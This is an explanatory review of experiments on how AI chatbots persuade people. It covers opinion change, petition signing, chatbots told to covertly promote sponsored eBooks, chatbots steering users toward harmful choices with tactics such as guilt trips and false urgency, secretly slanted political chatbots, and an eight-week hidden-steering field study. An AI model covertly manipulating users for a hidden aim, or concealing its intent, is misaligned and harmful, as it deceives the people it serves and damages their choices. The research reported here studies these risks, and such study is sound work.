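Velez and colleagues cite the AI Trials Observatory, a review that Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg published in November 2026 and plan to update as new trials appear. Across nine trials, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, so the average person who had a conversation would be more sceptical than about two-thirds of those who did not.

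Comparing effects in standard deviations (SD) can mislead when studies choose their participants differently. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o without safeguards reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 12.1 points, or 1.06 SD, more than twice the average in the review. But everybody in that experiment had picked a theory they were unsure about, so their starting answers were close together and the SD was only about 11 points. The conversation about basic income also moved people by about 12 points out of 100, but this was only 0.36 SD because participants started with a much wider range of views. Measured only in standard deviations, the conspiracy result would look about three times as large.

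According to Velez and colleagues, Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le found in a 2026 comparison that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models tended to be more persuasive than models from OpenAI, Google or xAI. The UK study tested models available by May 2025, so its average of 9.4 points may understate how persuasive the best current models are.

### From opinions to signatures

The popular claim is about what people do as well as what they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, published in PNAS, tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as the voting system, child poverty and the treatment of pigs on farms. Across two experiments, 14,779 UK adults talked to a chatbot for about seven minutes. To sign, participants had to open a separate web page, enter their name and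 email address and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. A control group chatted about something neutral, such as recycling.

The conversation increased the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second. Participants also gave the organisation about 8p more from a bonus of between 50p and £4. The persuasion was not entirely open, because the system prompts instructed the chatbots not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. But the chatbots explicitly argued for the petition, and most participants could probably work out the purpose of the conversation.

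Whatever changes opinions most may not also change behaviour most. Most earlier studies had assumed it would, and so measured only opinions. In the first experiment, the researchers compared 15 combinations of model and instructions and found almost no correlation (0.05) between how far each one moved opinions and how many signatures it produced. In the second, they compared eight strategies and found a correlation of 0.18, which could easily be due to chance.

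Telling the model to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions in the second experiment but the worst way to get signatures, increasing signing by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would act increased signing by 21.2 points, and leading them from small commitments to larger ones increased it by 20.6. Letting the model choose freely among all the techniques worked best, with an increase of 23.7 points.

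The explanation may be that different people were affected. Opinions changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing increased mostly among those who had. Suppose a resident already likes the new tram line but has never done anything about it. More facts about passenger numbers won't change their opinion much, but a chatbot that asks whether they have two minutes to sign a petition now may get a signature without changing their mind. The facts might move an opponent of the tram from 20 to 35 out of 100, but that person would still not sign.

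Opinions and actions could still be related despite the missing correlation. With 15 combinations, a result of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The eight strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which left little variation for opinions to explain. But the results are a good reason not to assume that the chatbot that changes opinions most would also win the most votes. Getting supporters to turn out can also decide an election, and an experiment that measures only opinions would miss any effect on turnout.

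Signing a petition is easier than changing a vote, leaving a job or refusing a vaccine. Hackenburg and colleagues recognise this limit, and it would be wrong to assume that a chatbot could raise the rate of these harder actions by 20 percentage points.

### Advertisements and human persuaders

Almost any conversation looks persuasive compared with political advertisements, which have weak effects. In 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck pooled 59 experiments and found that an advertisement moved people's ratings of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The open conversation about basic income had roughly ten times that effect.

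That comparison favours the chatbot, because people's views of basic income are easier to change than their views of a presidential candidate. When both argue about candidates, the gap shrinks to about four times for the Harris chatbot and one and a half times for the Trump one. A television advertisement usually lasts about 30 seconds, so it may persuade as well as a chatbot per minute of attention.

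Conversations seem to have longer-lasting effects than advertisements. In 2011, Alan Gerber and colleagues described a large experiment with television advertising for a candidate for governor of Texas. The advertisements had a strong effect at first, but most of it vanished within about a week. By that standard, keeping more than a third of an effect for a month is impressive.

Comparisons of AI with human persuaders have given more mixed results. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, describe earlier ones as inconsistent, but more demanding comparisons have tended to favour AI. In 2025, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found that a Claude model was better than humans at steering people's answers to a quiz, even though the humans could earn a bonus for succeeding. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*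 (2026), the AI also beat human experts.

These contests took place in writing, which suits a model that can produce two dozen relevant facts in a few minutes. They don't show that a chatbot would be more persuasive than a campaigner on the doorstep, let alone a trusted friend. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed other petition experiments and found that their own chatbots did about as well as methods such as canvassing in person, and often better. But those experiments involved different petitions, places and people, so the comparison is rough.

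### Paid and possibly polite participants

Most participants in these experiments were paid to take part. Somebody who rates a statement, listens to a chatbot argue for it and then gets the same question again can easily guess what the researchers expect. A helpful participant might raise their rating by a few points out of politeness, which researchers call a demand effect. A control group that chats about an unrelated topic, such as recycling, doesn't remove this effect, because its members have no reason to favour either side.

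Participants notice open persuasion. In the experiment on basic income, they rated the arguing chatbot 1.55 SD higher for trying to persuade them than other participants rated a chatbot that talked about autumn. Costello and colleagues reply that previous research found demand effects to be unimportant in online experiments. They add that participants who wanted to please the researchers should also have said they would share posts in favour of the conspiracy theories, but this mostly did not happen. The second argument is not entirely convincing, because a person might change a private rating to be polite but be unwilling to share a public post.

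Other results are harder to explain by politeness. Some participants went beyond moving a slider and gave a campaign group their real names and email addresses. In Schoenegger and colleagues' quiz, people earned money for correct answers but still followed the AI towards wrong ones. In the UK study, part of the effect remained after a month, when participants had less reason to remember which side the chatbot had taken. If politeness produced a 10-point shift, likely Harris voters should have moved more than 1.51 points towards Trump, unless people are less polite about candidates they dislike. Demand effects may have inflated some of the results by a few points, but they can't plausibly account for all of them.

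The choice of participants may matter more. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues tested single conversations about basic income on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. DeepSeek V3.2 moved these participants by 0.56 SD and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82 SD. In the main experiment, a conversation on the same subject moved registered voters from three US states by only 0.36 SD. The two tests differed in other ways, so the sample may not explain the whole difference. But most of the other experiments also relied on people who regularly take online surveys, and these people may read more carefully or be more open to a stranger's arguments than the average voter.

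Payment also makes participants more attentive. Someone who is paid £12 an hour to discuss the voting system will probably read what the chatbot writes, while a user who has asked for a recipe can ignore a political argument or close the window. Tappin argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that a message's total effect depends on how many people it reaches as well as how far it moves each of them. For example, an advertisement that moves a million viewers by 1 point has twice the total effect of a chatbot that moves 50,000 users by 10 points.

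## Whether chatbots can steer choices without being noticed

In most experiments on open argument, participants could tell which side the chatbot was on. The claim that chatbots secretly manipulate people also requires concealment, and the best evidence for that comes from experiments in which researchers gave a chatbot a hidden aim. When people asked the chatbot for help with a related choice, it changed many of their choices, and in most of the experiments only a minority reported that anything was wrong. But nearly all of these choices were small or hypothetical, and it is hard to measure what people notice.

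### The eBook experiment

The strongest test resembles the sponsored kettle example. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Software randomly marked one in five of the books on their screens as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average as good as the others. If promotion had no effect, about 20% of people would choose a sponsored book.

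About 400 people used each of five versions of the shop:

- **Search:** an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top.
- **Listing:** a chatbot that listed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally.
- **Promotion:** a chatbot whose system prompt told it to push sponsored books strongly and never to reveal that it was doing so.
- **Labelled promotion:** a chatbot that also pushed sponsored books, but with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each one.
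- **Subtle promotion:** a chatbot with instructions to persuade so discreetly that shoppers would not notice any bias.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Said they noticed bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Listing | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Promotion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labelled promotion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Subtle promotion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

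Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference, and the gap between 22.4% and 26.8% could be due to chance. The instruction to promote had a much larger effect. It worked about equally well with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, so any business that can write a system prompt could probably do the same.

The labels and warning may have helped a little. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a drop of up to 15 percentage points. The researchers ran the labelled and subtle versions about two weeks after the other three, so comparisons between the earlier and later versions assume that both groups of recruits were alike.

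The chatbots rarely lied to steer shoppers. They praised sponsored books lavishly, tied them to the shopper's stated tastes and wrote 67 more words about them on average. They described the other books flatly or added caveats. Shoppers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did more to play down the alternatives. Salvi and colleagues did not control which tactics the chatbots used, so the tactics may not have caused the difference. But playing down a book would be especially hard to notice, because a shopper can't see how warmly the chatbot would have described it if it had been sponsored.

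### How many shoppers noticed

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked out the books the system had seemed to favour. Their detection score was the percentage of those books that were sponsored, so someone who picked two books, one of them sponsored, scored 50%. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

The score therefore combines noticing a bias with identifying the right books. In the promotion version, 22.3% of shoppers reported bias, and on average 80% of the books they named were sponsored, which gives a score of about 18%. When the promotion was subtler, 14.6% reported bias and 68% of the books they named were sponsored, so the score fell to 9.5%.

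Even that 14.6% may overstate how many people noticed the subtle chatbot's steering. About 11% of shoppers reported bias when the chatbot described every book neutrally, and the difference could be due to chance. Some shoppers clearly noticed the steering, though, because they identified sponsored books far more accurately than people in the listing version did.

Six in ten shoppers who used the labelled version said they had noticed no bias, although they had received a warning and seen labels. Some may have ignored the labels. Others may have noticed that the chatbot was promoting certain books but not considered this "bias", since shops promote things all the time. If so, some shoppers who used the unlabelled versions may also have felt a sales push without reporting it.

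### What subtlety costs

Hiding the intent made the chatbot about half as effective for the imaginary sponsor. Compared with the 20% expected by chance, ordinary promotion led to about 41 extra sponsored choices per 100 shoppers, and subtle promotion led to about 21.

The detection score also fell by about half. In both versions, the chatbot won a little over two extra choices for each percentage point of detection. A shop that lost a customer whenever somebody correctly caught it would therefore gain no more choices per lost customer by being subtle, although it would be caught less often overall. A shop that only wanted to escape most shoppers' notice would also have little need for subtlety, because more than three-quarters reported no bias even when the chatbot pushed hard.

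Influence that nearly every user misses can still be easy to discover by comparing users' reports. If a million people used the subtle chatbot, about 146,000 would say it was biased. That number alone would prove little, since about 107,000 would say the same of a neutral chatbot that listed sponsored books first. But a consumer group could ask the people who complained which products the chatbot had favoured, and the same sponsors would keep coming up, a pattern that a single shopper can't see.

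### A book or a dollar

Salvi and colleagues also tested whether people valued the books they had chosen. Participants could keep their book or exchange it for a dollar. The researchers then told them about the sponsorship, identified the sponsored books and let them decide again.

| Version | Kept the book before learning the truth | Kept it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Listing | 30.3% | 27.0% |
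| Promotion | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labelled promotion | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Subtle promotion | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Before they learned the truth, shoppers who had used a promoting chatbot were at least as likely as the others to keep their book rather than take cash. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had really convinced people, because those who had only given in to pressure would have been quicker to take the money. That is reasonable, but most participants can't have been strongly convinced, since nearly two-thirds preferred a dollar to their book, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. In a pilot, almost everyone took the cash when offered $2.

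Some people changed their choice after being told the truth. In the promotion version, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book (about one in six) now took the dollar, while five people switched the other way. In the search version, only about one in 13 gave up their book. The share who kept their book fell just as much in the labelled version as in the unlabelled ones, which suggests that people learned something from the explanation at the end that they had not learned from the warning and labels.

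Most people who had kept their book still kept it. They had not necessarily made a bad choice, because the sponsored books were as good as the rest. But a real sponsor might pay to promote a worse or more expensive book, and the shopper would lose by choosing it.

### When the hidden aim is harmful

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that tried to steer people towards bad choices. They recruited 233 people through the Chinese app WeChat and the research website Prolific. Some helped an imaginary customer choose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. Others considered emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each case had one good option and three harmful ones. For the products, the harmful options were a probable scam, one that was over budget and one with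 a low initial price but high long-term fees.

Participants rated the options before and after talking to GPT-4o for at least ten turns. In one version, the chatbot tried to help. In another, its hidden instructions offered 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for another and none for the good option. In a third, the chatbot had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

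| Chatbot | Harmful shifts, purchases | Harmful shifts, emotional problems | Mentioned a hidden motive, purchases | Mentioned a hidden motive, emotional problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 28.9% | 9.7% |

A harmful shift means that the person's favourite changed from the good option to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another. Such shifts were surprisingly common even with the helpful chatbot, so the effect of the hidden aim on purchases is the gap of about 33 percentage points, not the full 61%. The gap may be smaller, because the paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8% for the same comparison, a gap of 26.5 points. For emotional problems, the gap was about 30 points.

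The list of tactics didn't make the chatbot more effective. A hidden aim was enough to steer people, so a company wouldn't need to study psychology to do it. The list may have made people more suspicious about purchases, but with only about 39 people in each group, the difference between 13.2% and 28.9% could be due to chance. Between 76% and 87% of participants called the manipulative chatbots helpful.

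This experiment shows that the steering can work against people's interests, which the eBook experiment could not show. But its participants were choosing for somebody else, from fictional, unbranded products, and they lost nothing if they chose badly. A person spending their own money might look for reviews of the fitness tracker and find hardly any. The chatbot also had each participant's personality test results.

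### Politically slanted chatbots

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested chatbots with a hidden political slant on 299 Democrats and Republicans. They added an instruction to every message that participants sent to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. One instruction was "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat", as quoted by Petrova (2025) in *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions*. Another version of the chatbot had a conservative slant, and a third had none.

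Participants first used the chatbot to learn about two obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. The chatbot's slant often shifted their opinions, even against their own party's usual view. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot became more favourable to conservative proposals than those who talked to the neutral one. The liberal chatbot did not increase support for liberal proposals more than the neutral one did, partly because the neutral one had already moved both parties towards them. A chatbot without political instructions may therefore not be a neutral baseline.

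In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money between four services and asked the chatbot for feedback on their plan. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. The slanted chatbots used similar persuasive techniques to the neutral one and differed mainly in which considerations they emphasised, such as security or fairness, so they could steer people without making false claims.

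Afterwards, 54% of the people who had talked to a slanted chatbot said that it was probably or definitely biased. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the chatbot influenced these people and those who had not noticed the bias, but warn that they may have had too few participants to detect one. Petrova therefore goes further than the evidence allows in reporting that those who noticed were "just as influenced".

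Another problem is that participants weren't randomly assigned to notice the slant. Some conversations were probably more blatant than others, and a blatant slant may be both easier to notice and more forceful. Suppose a blatant slant would move people by 10 points if they didn't notice it, but only 5 if they did. If a mild slant that nobody notices also moves people by 5 points, the two groups will look equally influenced, even though noticing halved the effect. The study does show that noticing a slant doesn't make people immune, since many participants noticed and the slant still had a clear effect overall.

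### A friendly manner and false health advice

The way a chatbot talks can also make people less wary. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people they were helping test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and got a false answer. One answer falsely claimed that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, according to the Penn State University article *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). People trusted the assistant more when its answers were more conversational.

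Liao and Sundar argue that a conversational style makes people less likely to think of the program as a machine that lacks human judgement. They also gave some participants a button to verify the answer. A small warning icon alone did not reduce trust, but people who clicked the button found the information less credible. When checking was voluntary, nearly half of participants clicked, and they may have been more sceptical to begin with.

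The experiment is not direct evidence of covert steering, because the health assistant had no sponsor or hidden goal and the researchers measured trust, not whether anyone would refuse chemotherapy. It does suggest that a friendly manner could help a chatbot steer people. Companies also have an innocent reason to make chatbots friendly, since people like them that way.

### Why the detection rates differ

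The share of people who noticed the steering ranged from under a tenth to over half in these experiments, partly because researchers measured noticing in different ways.

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) used the most demanding measure: participants could flag suspicious replies as they read them. The 150 participants were asked to plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes flattered them, favoured a brand or added content they had not asked for. 80% flagged none of the manipulative replies.

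| Experiment | What counted as noticing | Share who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues, eBooks | Answering yes to a question about bias | 15% to 22% without labels |
| Sabour and colleagues, harmful choices | Mentioning a hidden motive without a direct question | 8% to 29% |
| Fisher and colleagues, politics | Calling bias likely or definite in a follow-up question | 54% |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues, planning tasks | Flagging at least one manipulative reply | 20% |

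Asking people directly about bias can make them suspect something they had not considered, while an open question misses people who suspected something but didn't say so. The chatbots were also slanted in different ways, and one told to answer as a radical is presumably easier to catch than one that writes a dull description of a rival book.

People also report things that did not happen. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 29.5% of participants who had seen no AI label said they had seen one. A detection rate therefore means little without the rate of false alarms among people whose chatbot had no hidden aim. The eBook experiment comes close to measuring that false alarm rate with its neutral descriptions, but the sponsored book came first there too, so some of the 11% who reported bias may have noticed the order.

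Noticing manipulation is also different from resisting it. In the planning tasks, people flagged only 4% of flattering replies but 14% of those in which the chatbot implied that it had human feelings or experiences. They followed the chatbot's suggestions about equally often in both cases (77% and 73%). An alert at the moment of manipulation reduced the share of steered suggestions that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%, but didn't make them flag more replies. Each group had only about 30 people. No group used an honest chatbot, so the results don't show how much of the 71.7% was due to manipulation.

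### People who had asked for help

Participants in all these experiments used the chatbot for help with the same topic on which it was slanted or wrong. The eBook shoppers wanted a recommendation, and the participants playing mayor wanted comments on their budget. Even in the task on obscure political topics, about four in five people began by asking what the topic was. This makes steering much easier to hide, because the chatbot does not have to change the subject or find a reason to mention its sponsor.

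Most participants also had weak preferences or little knowledge. A reader who wants a good thriller may be almost equally happy with any of five, so one warm description can determine which they choose. Sabour and colleagues found that people kept the good option as their favourite in 29.9% of emotional cases but only 12.6% of purchases. They suggest that people rely more on their own intuition in emotional cases. The cases differed in other ways too, but the result fits the idea that chatbots steer people most easily when people have little other basis for choosing.

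A test by Velez and colleagues also shows how much the setting matters. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly biased in favor of it. This moved opinions by 0.168 SD, with 0.101 SD remaining three weeks later. When people chose their own topics, eight weeks with a chatbot that secretly argued about basic income moved opinions by only 0.034 SD. The issues differed, so the setting doesn't explain the whole gap, but people who chose their own topics often gave the chatbot no chance to argue.

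### Expensive purchases and firm opinions

Nobody in these experiments paid for what they chose. Persuasion that sways a choice between two free books may have no effect on someone comparing a $900 laptop with a $1,300 one, because that buyer has a good reason to read reviews, ask a friend or visit another shop. Buyers can also return a laptop that disappoints them. The 61% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people a chatbot could steer towards an expensive product.

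Some costly decisions, such as choosing an insurance policy or a pension, are harder to check. Few people can judge these products well, and they may not discover a bad choice for years. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a trial with 6,474 people in which up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships, including over 60% for high-stakes recommendations. This shows that people follow chatbots' advice on serious matters too. It doesn't show that they would follow harmful advice as readily, because people often have good reasons to follow good advice. Even a small hidden bias in a chatbot's advice could be very profitable for a company that sells mortgages.

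A chatbot that can influence small choices may not change broader views. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) had 576 Americans talk openly about sustainability with animated characters, including a beluga whale, talk about it with a text chatbot, or have no conversation. The characters led people to choose products with less packaging slightly more often in an imaginary shop, while the text chatbot had no effect on these choices. Neither the characters nor the text chatbot clearly changed support for environmental policies or donations.

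The political evidence is similarly limited. Fisher and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that few people had opinions about. Their budget task involved more familiar issues, such as schools and policing, but an imaginary mayor can move money without going against a party or explaining the decision to voters. Opinions of well-known candidates are much harder to change, as the small effect of the openly pro-Trump chatbot showed. A hidden version would probably have to argue less forcefully, as the subtle bookseller did, so one conversation with it is unlikely to have a larger effect.

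## Whether hidden steering adds up in everyday use

When a shopper asks a chatbot for a book, the conversation is already on the subject a hidden sponsor cares about. People mostly use chatbots for things other than politics, so a chatbot with a hidden political aim rarely has such an opening. Steering could still matter if small remarks added up over months, or if tiny effects on millions of people changed an election result. In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues tested this with a field experiment in which people used a slanted chatbot for eight weeks.

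### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search and voice conversations among its features, and emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 people enrolled. Those who already used another chatbot could import a document describing their preferences. For four weeks, participants earned small payments for tasks such as planning a trip or fact-checking political claims. Their average trust in the service rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale over that time.

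In early August, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot that had hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income. Another 1,106 used the ordinary chatbot. The other 632 used the ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject they liked.

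The hidden instructions told the model to watch for conversations about jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare. It could then mention basic income in passing and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. If there was no natural opening, it was not supposed to raise the subject.

The researchers chose basic income partly because it fits into many everyday conversations. It is also a policy an AI company might want to promote. A non-profit chaired by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has studied basic income as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

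| | Eight weeks of hidden steering | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the chatbot's side | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | Just below 0 to 0.069 | 0.305 to 0.412 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Votes gained in an imaginary referendum | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for votes | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

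Velez and colleagues found an effect of hidden steering so small that it could be due to chance. They call it statistically significant because they had planned to test only for movement towards the chatbot's side. A test for movement in either direction would give a borderline result. Even if the effect is real, eight weeks of steering shifted people's views about as much as a single political advertisement does.

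The effect also showed no sign of growing. Participants answered one of the questions about basic income every week, and the steered group did not differ detectably from the others in any of the seven weekly surveys.

### How rarely the subject came up

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the steered group to hear about basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added a featured economics story and a list of suggested conversation topics to the service for all three groups. Exposure rose to 60% by the end. The researchers estimate that reaching 60% would have taken another 11 weeks without these additions.

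The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the steered group's conversations. Participants had about 18 conversations each in which they wrote something that could have led to the subject, and the chatbot mentioned it in only 11% of those.

It would have had even fewer chances with other political subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%. The war in Iran came up in 0.7%, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%, or one conversation in 2,500. A company that wanted to change people's views on abortion would have to wait a very long time or keep raising the subject unprompted. When Grok kept bringing up South Africa unprompted, users noticed at once.

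### Where the tenfold gap comes from

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden steering. This could be because many people in the steered group never heard the argument, or because it had little effect on those who did. The data make it possible to estimate how much each explanation contributes.

The chatbot did not always argue its assigned side when it mentioned basic income. It sometimes hedged, especially when it was supposed to oppose the policy, and often listed the benefits first. Among people who completed the final survey, the hidden instructions raised by 51 percentage points the share who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. If the instructions affected only the people who had such a conversation because of them, the average effect on those people was the original 0.034 SD divided by 0.51, or about 0.068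 SD, allowing for rounding.

So if everyone had heard the argument, the effect would have been about twice as large, but still only about a fifth of the 0.36 SD from the open conversation. The effect was therefore smaller than the open conversation's by a factor of about two because the argument came up rarely, and by a further factor of about five because passing remarks were less persuasive.

The remarks were weak partly because they were short. In a typical conversation with hidden steering, the sentences that mentioned basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The person was also thinking about something else, such as a household budget, and had no reason to respond to the argument.

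The fivefold difference may be partly because the effect of steering had faded by the time it was measured. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation within minutes, while many people in the steered group had last heard the argument weeks earlier. Among participants whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument in the 24 hours before they finished the final survey, the estimated effect on those who heard it was 0.14 SD, about twice the estimate for the full sample. But these participants were not chosen at random, and the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance. Participants may also have inflated the open conversation's result by being polite to a chatbot that was obviously arguing a case.

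The estimate of 0.068 SD is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.136. If the true effect were at the upper end, the open conversation would be less than three times as effective as the remarks.

Participants whose earlier conversations had suggested more openings for the chatbot to argue its side went on to hear more arguments, but they were no more persuaded. However, even the third with the most predicted openings averaged only 1.87 conversations in which the chatbot did this, compared with 0.78 in the third with the fewest. The effect of 50 such arguments is unknown. The experiment is good evidence that repetition is hard to arrange without raising suspicion, but much weaker evidence about whether repetition persuades people.

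### What the users sensed

Some people seem to have suspected they were being steered. At the end of the eight weeks, the steered group was more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot felt biased (by 0.120 SD) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.128 SD). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues asked about bias only once, so their results can't show whether suspicion grew over time.

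These differences are small. The gap in perceived persuasion was 0.13 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to about one person in eight giving a rating one step higher and the rest not changing theirs. The open conversation raised the same rating about 12 times as much.

The researchers argue that steering would cost a company customers. That is plausible, but this experiment only weakly supports it. The steered group trusted the chatbot as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. The payments for weekly conversations may have kept dissatisfied people from leaving, so a company that doesn't pay its users might lose more of them. But ordinary users might also put up with a slight slant in a product they find useful, especially if switching meant losing years of saved conversations.

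### How often people talk politics with chatbots

If a chatbot steered people only when politics came up, its chances to do so would depend on how often people raised the subject. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports on 250,000 US conversations from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Only 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. That last figure is roughly 25 conversations, and EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) notes that it was the upper end of Anthropic's confidence interval.

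Interest in politics rose sharply as the US midterms approached. On Election Day, about 10% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue.

*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026), an independent analysis of an earlier dataset from the company, found a similar pattern. Politics made up about half a percent of US conversations in April and May, roughly the same as home furnishing, and only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. That is about 0.015% of all conversations, close to the share who asked for voting advice in September, although the categories are not identical. The share of political conversations rose by about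 20% in states that held primary elections in May.

These figures all come from one company's product, and Claude users may differ from ChatGPT users. But the results were similar on the experimental service, where 0.74% of conversations during the eight weeks were about the midterms.

A small share of conversations can still involve a large share of people. If users average 40 conversations a month with a chatbot and one in 200 is about elections, there would be one election conversation for every five users, so up to one user in five could have had one that month. In the field experiment, basic income came up in 3.4% of conversations but reached 60% of people.

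Polls count people rather than conversations, so their figures are higher. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) describes a May survey of 1,892 people by the polling company Change Research. About 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, with the share ranging from 21% of voters under 35 to 8% of those over 65. Far more (62%) planned to use Google Search, which often shows an AI-written summary above the results. Only 14% thought AI tools gave more accurate information about candidates than the candidates themselves did, while 36% thought the opposite.

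The article concludes that AI could decide close races. One reason for doubt is that only 9% of undecided voters in the survey planned to consult a chatbot. People who follow politics closely are more likely to ask chatbots about it, and they usually have firmer opinions. But 9% of undecided voters could still matter in a very close race, and people may consult a chatbot at the last minute without planning to. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that some voters were asking AI to research their ballots and even to decide their votes.

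### Receiving a message and accepting it

Political scientists have long separated persuasion into two steps. In 1992, John Zaller argued that people must first receive a message and can then accept or reject it. The calculation for basic income uses the same steps, with 51 points of exposure for receiving and 0.068 SD for accepting.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) used the two steps to estimate the cost to a campaign of persuading a voter with a chatbot. They first ran two survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants in total. Claude models available at the time were about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a teacher and as real campaign advertisements. A month after the first experiment, people who had talked to the chatbot or watched the video still showed about 5 percentage points more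 support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents.

The researchers then tried to get people to talk to a chatbot voluntarily. They advertised through Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, first offering people no payment and then offering $1 for a conversation. They also calculated the cost of recruiting people through the survey website Prolific and, for comparison, estimated the cost of YouTube ads that viewers can't skip.

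| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 percentage points | $100 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement without payment | $3.68 | 5 percentage points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement with $1 offer | $2.64 | 5 percentage points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 percentage points | $48 |

The chatbot's apparent cost advantage depends almost entirely on Chen and colleagues' assumption that an advertisement would keep only 1% of its experimental effect in real life, while the chatbot would keep all of its effect. The 1% figure was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked about advertisements, and the median was 14%. At 14%, YouTube advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot's effect also shrank to 14%, its cost per persuaded voter would rise to between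 about $340 and $530. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, and noticed that people who came through Meta engaged with it less than those on Prolific did.

"Persuaded voter" is also a generous term, because the experiments measured opinions about policies, not votes.

Few people accept an invitation to discuss politics with a chatbot. Of 8,253 people who saw an advertisement offering $1, 73 wrote the chatbot two or more messages. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans might produce about 57,000 extra votes.

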